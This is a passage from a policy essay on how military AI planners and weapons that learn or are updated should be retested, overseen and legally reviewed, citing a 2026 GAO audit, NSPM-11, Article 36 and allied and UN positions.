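In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of AI in Pentagon weapons and other projects. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged the projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included tools for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

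*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies, reports that the audit found the AI oversight office 70% understaffed, nearly half the plan for carrying out the responsible-AI policy unfinished, and the main coordinating council going months without meeting. If those figures are right, the department would struggle to supervise frequent updates, since each one adds tests, records and decisions. The audit is weaker evidence about planning tools in particular, because the projects Eisner describes are closer to weapons.

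In the same year, the Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic's models in its classified work after a dispute over the limits the company set on their use. NSPM-11 later told agencies to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations, in a summary accompanying Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describes the rule as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

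Replacing a supplier's model changes all its parameters at once. For a planner that writes in ordinary language, the new model might produce a different plan in almost every situation. In the inequality above, d would then be close to 100%, and the old model's results would provide almost no assurance about the new one. Officers would also have to learn where the replacement tends to fail. If the supplier's contract has ended, the staff may be unable to go back to the old version.

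Some of the earlier work would still be useful if the model were replaced. Testers could give the replacement the same hidden cases, and any checks outside the model would still apply. A headquarters that had run a second supplier's model in shadow mode would already know how it behaved on local problems. Running a second model takes money and computing power, but changes of model may become more common because NSPM-11 directs the department to bring in advanced models from several suppliers quickly.

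The White House memorandum also calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A commercial provider that updated its model overnight could therefore not simply pass the update on to a headquarters. The memorandum sets no numerical threshold for "materially" either. One practical measure would be the share of plans that change when the system is given the same set of situations before and after an update.

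### The case for dropping the retest

The strongest argument against retesting after each change is that the delay can lead to deaths. While testers examine an update, crews fly with a version known to be out of date. Most updates are small and harmless, and the tests use past situations, which may no longer reflect how an opponent fights. If the staff monitors results closely and can roll back an update within minutes, it might do better to approve the learning process once and let updates through without retesting each one.

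An illustrative calculation shows when this would be right. Suppose the outdated version causes the loss of one extra aircraft every ten days and a retest takes two days. The delay then results in 0.2 extra losses on average. Suppose also that 5% of updates are harmful, that a harmful update causes the loss of two extra aircraft a day, and that the test catches 95% of harmful updates.

| Time until staff roll back a harmful update | Aircraft the test saves per update | Aircraft the two-day delay costs |
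|---|---|---|
| Three days | 0.285 | 0.2 |
| One day | 0.095 | 0.2 |

The retest is worth its delay if staff take three days to notice a harmful update, but if they notice in one day, the delay loses more aircraft than the retest saves. The argument for dropping retests is therefore sound under some conditions, and a rule that required a long test for every small change could do harm.

A test shorter than two days is usually possible. The delay from a one-hour automated test would lead to the loss of only 0.004 aircraft. Even if the test caught only half of the harmful updates, it would save 0.05 aircraft when staff noticed faults within a day. This supports short automated tests for every update and longer tests for updates that change many plans or affect dangerous decisions.

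The calculation also assumes that staff will notice the harm. They may notice extra aircraft losses within days but miss that a planner has become worse at rare rescues. Rollback cannot reverse a strike on the wrong building. Many safety tests also stay valid even as stored tactical cases become outdated, since a plan that leaves a tanker without enough fuel to get home is dangerous whatever tactics the opponent adopts.

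The U.S. documents from 2026 favor speed but still require testing. NSPM-11 states that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy, but it requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. Instruction 8430.01 moves testing into daily development and keeps periodic, independent government tests of cyber resilience.

### Legal review of weapons that change

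Lawyers, like testers, have to decide when their earlier approval no longer holds. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when the Defense Department modifies them.

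The treaty does not mention software updates, but in 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published a guide that extends review to weapons modified after approval. For a system that learns, a lawyer needs to know whether an update could change what the weapon attacks or how much harm it causes. An update to the estimate of how quickly launchers leave may matter little. If retraining made a target recogniser mistake ambulances for missile trucks more often, the earlier legal conclusion might no longer hold, even though nobody had changed the weapon's purpose.

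A legal review could cover a range of future versions, as a medical plan does. The lawyer would approve limits on targets, places and error rates, and any version that exceeded them would return for review. Showing that the rate of mistaken attacks on ambulances is below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 3,000 independent cases, as it would for any other rare failure.

Whether Article 36 covers planning tools is disputed. Its phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that picks targets can determine how a force fights. A tool that schedules fuel deliveries has a much weaker connection to the law on attacks. Commanders have to follow the law when they carry out a plan, even where no weapons review applies.

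Most government positions concern weapons, though a few cover military AI more broadly. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for regular reviews and reliability tests, especially as systems learn and evolve or enter new settings. NATO's AI principles, which allies adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance across a system's whole life, within well-defined uses. Both permit systems that learn in use, but neither specifies how many trials are needed or how large an update must be to require a new approval.

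Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a ban on those that target people, and limits on the rest. A weapon that rewrote its own target-recognition rules in the field would be hard to reconcile with the first ban, but one that adjusted a single forecast within tested limits might be acceptable.

A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate is to work on elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. China has proposed defining unacceptable autonomous weapons partly by their ability to learn and expand their functions beyond human expectations. But China's definition also requires that people be unable to intervene or stop the weapon once it starts, so a planning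 system would fall outside it if officers approved every strike, however much the system learned.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, comes closest to covering a learning planner. It applies to military AI in general and says that states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that systems which keep learning or updating have not lost critical safety features. The declaration is not legally binding, and its wording would allow a state to monitor a planner in use without retesting each version. Such monitoring would protect rarely used abilities only if it included regular tests of them.
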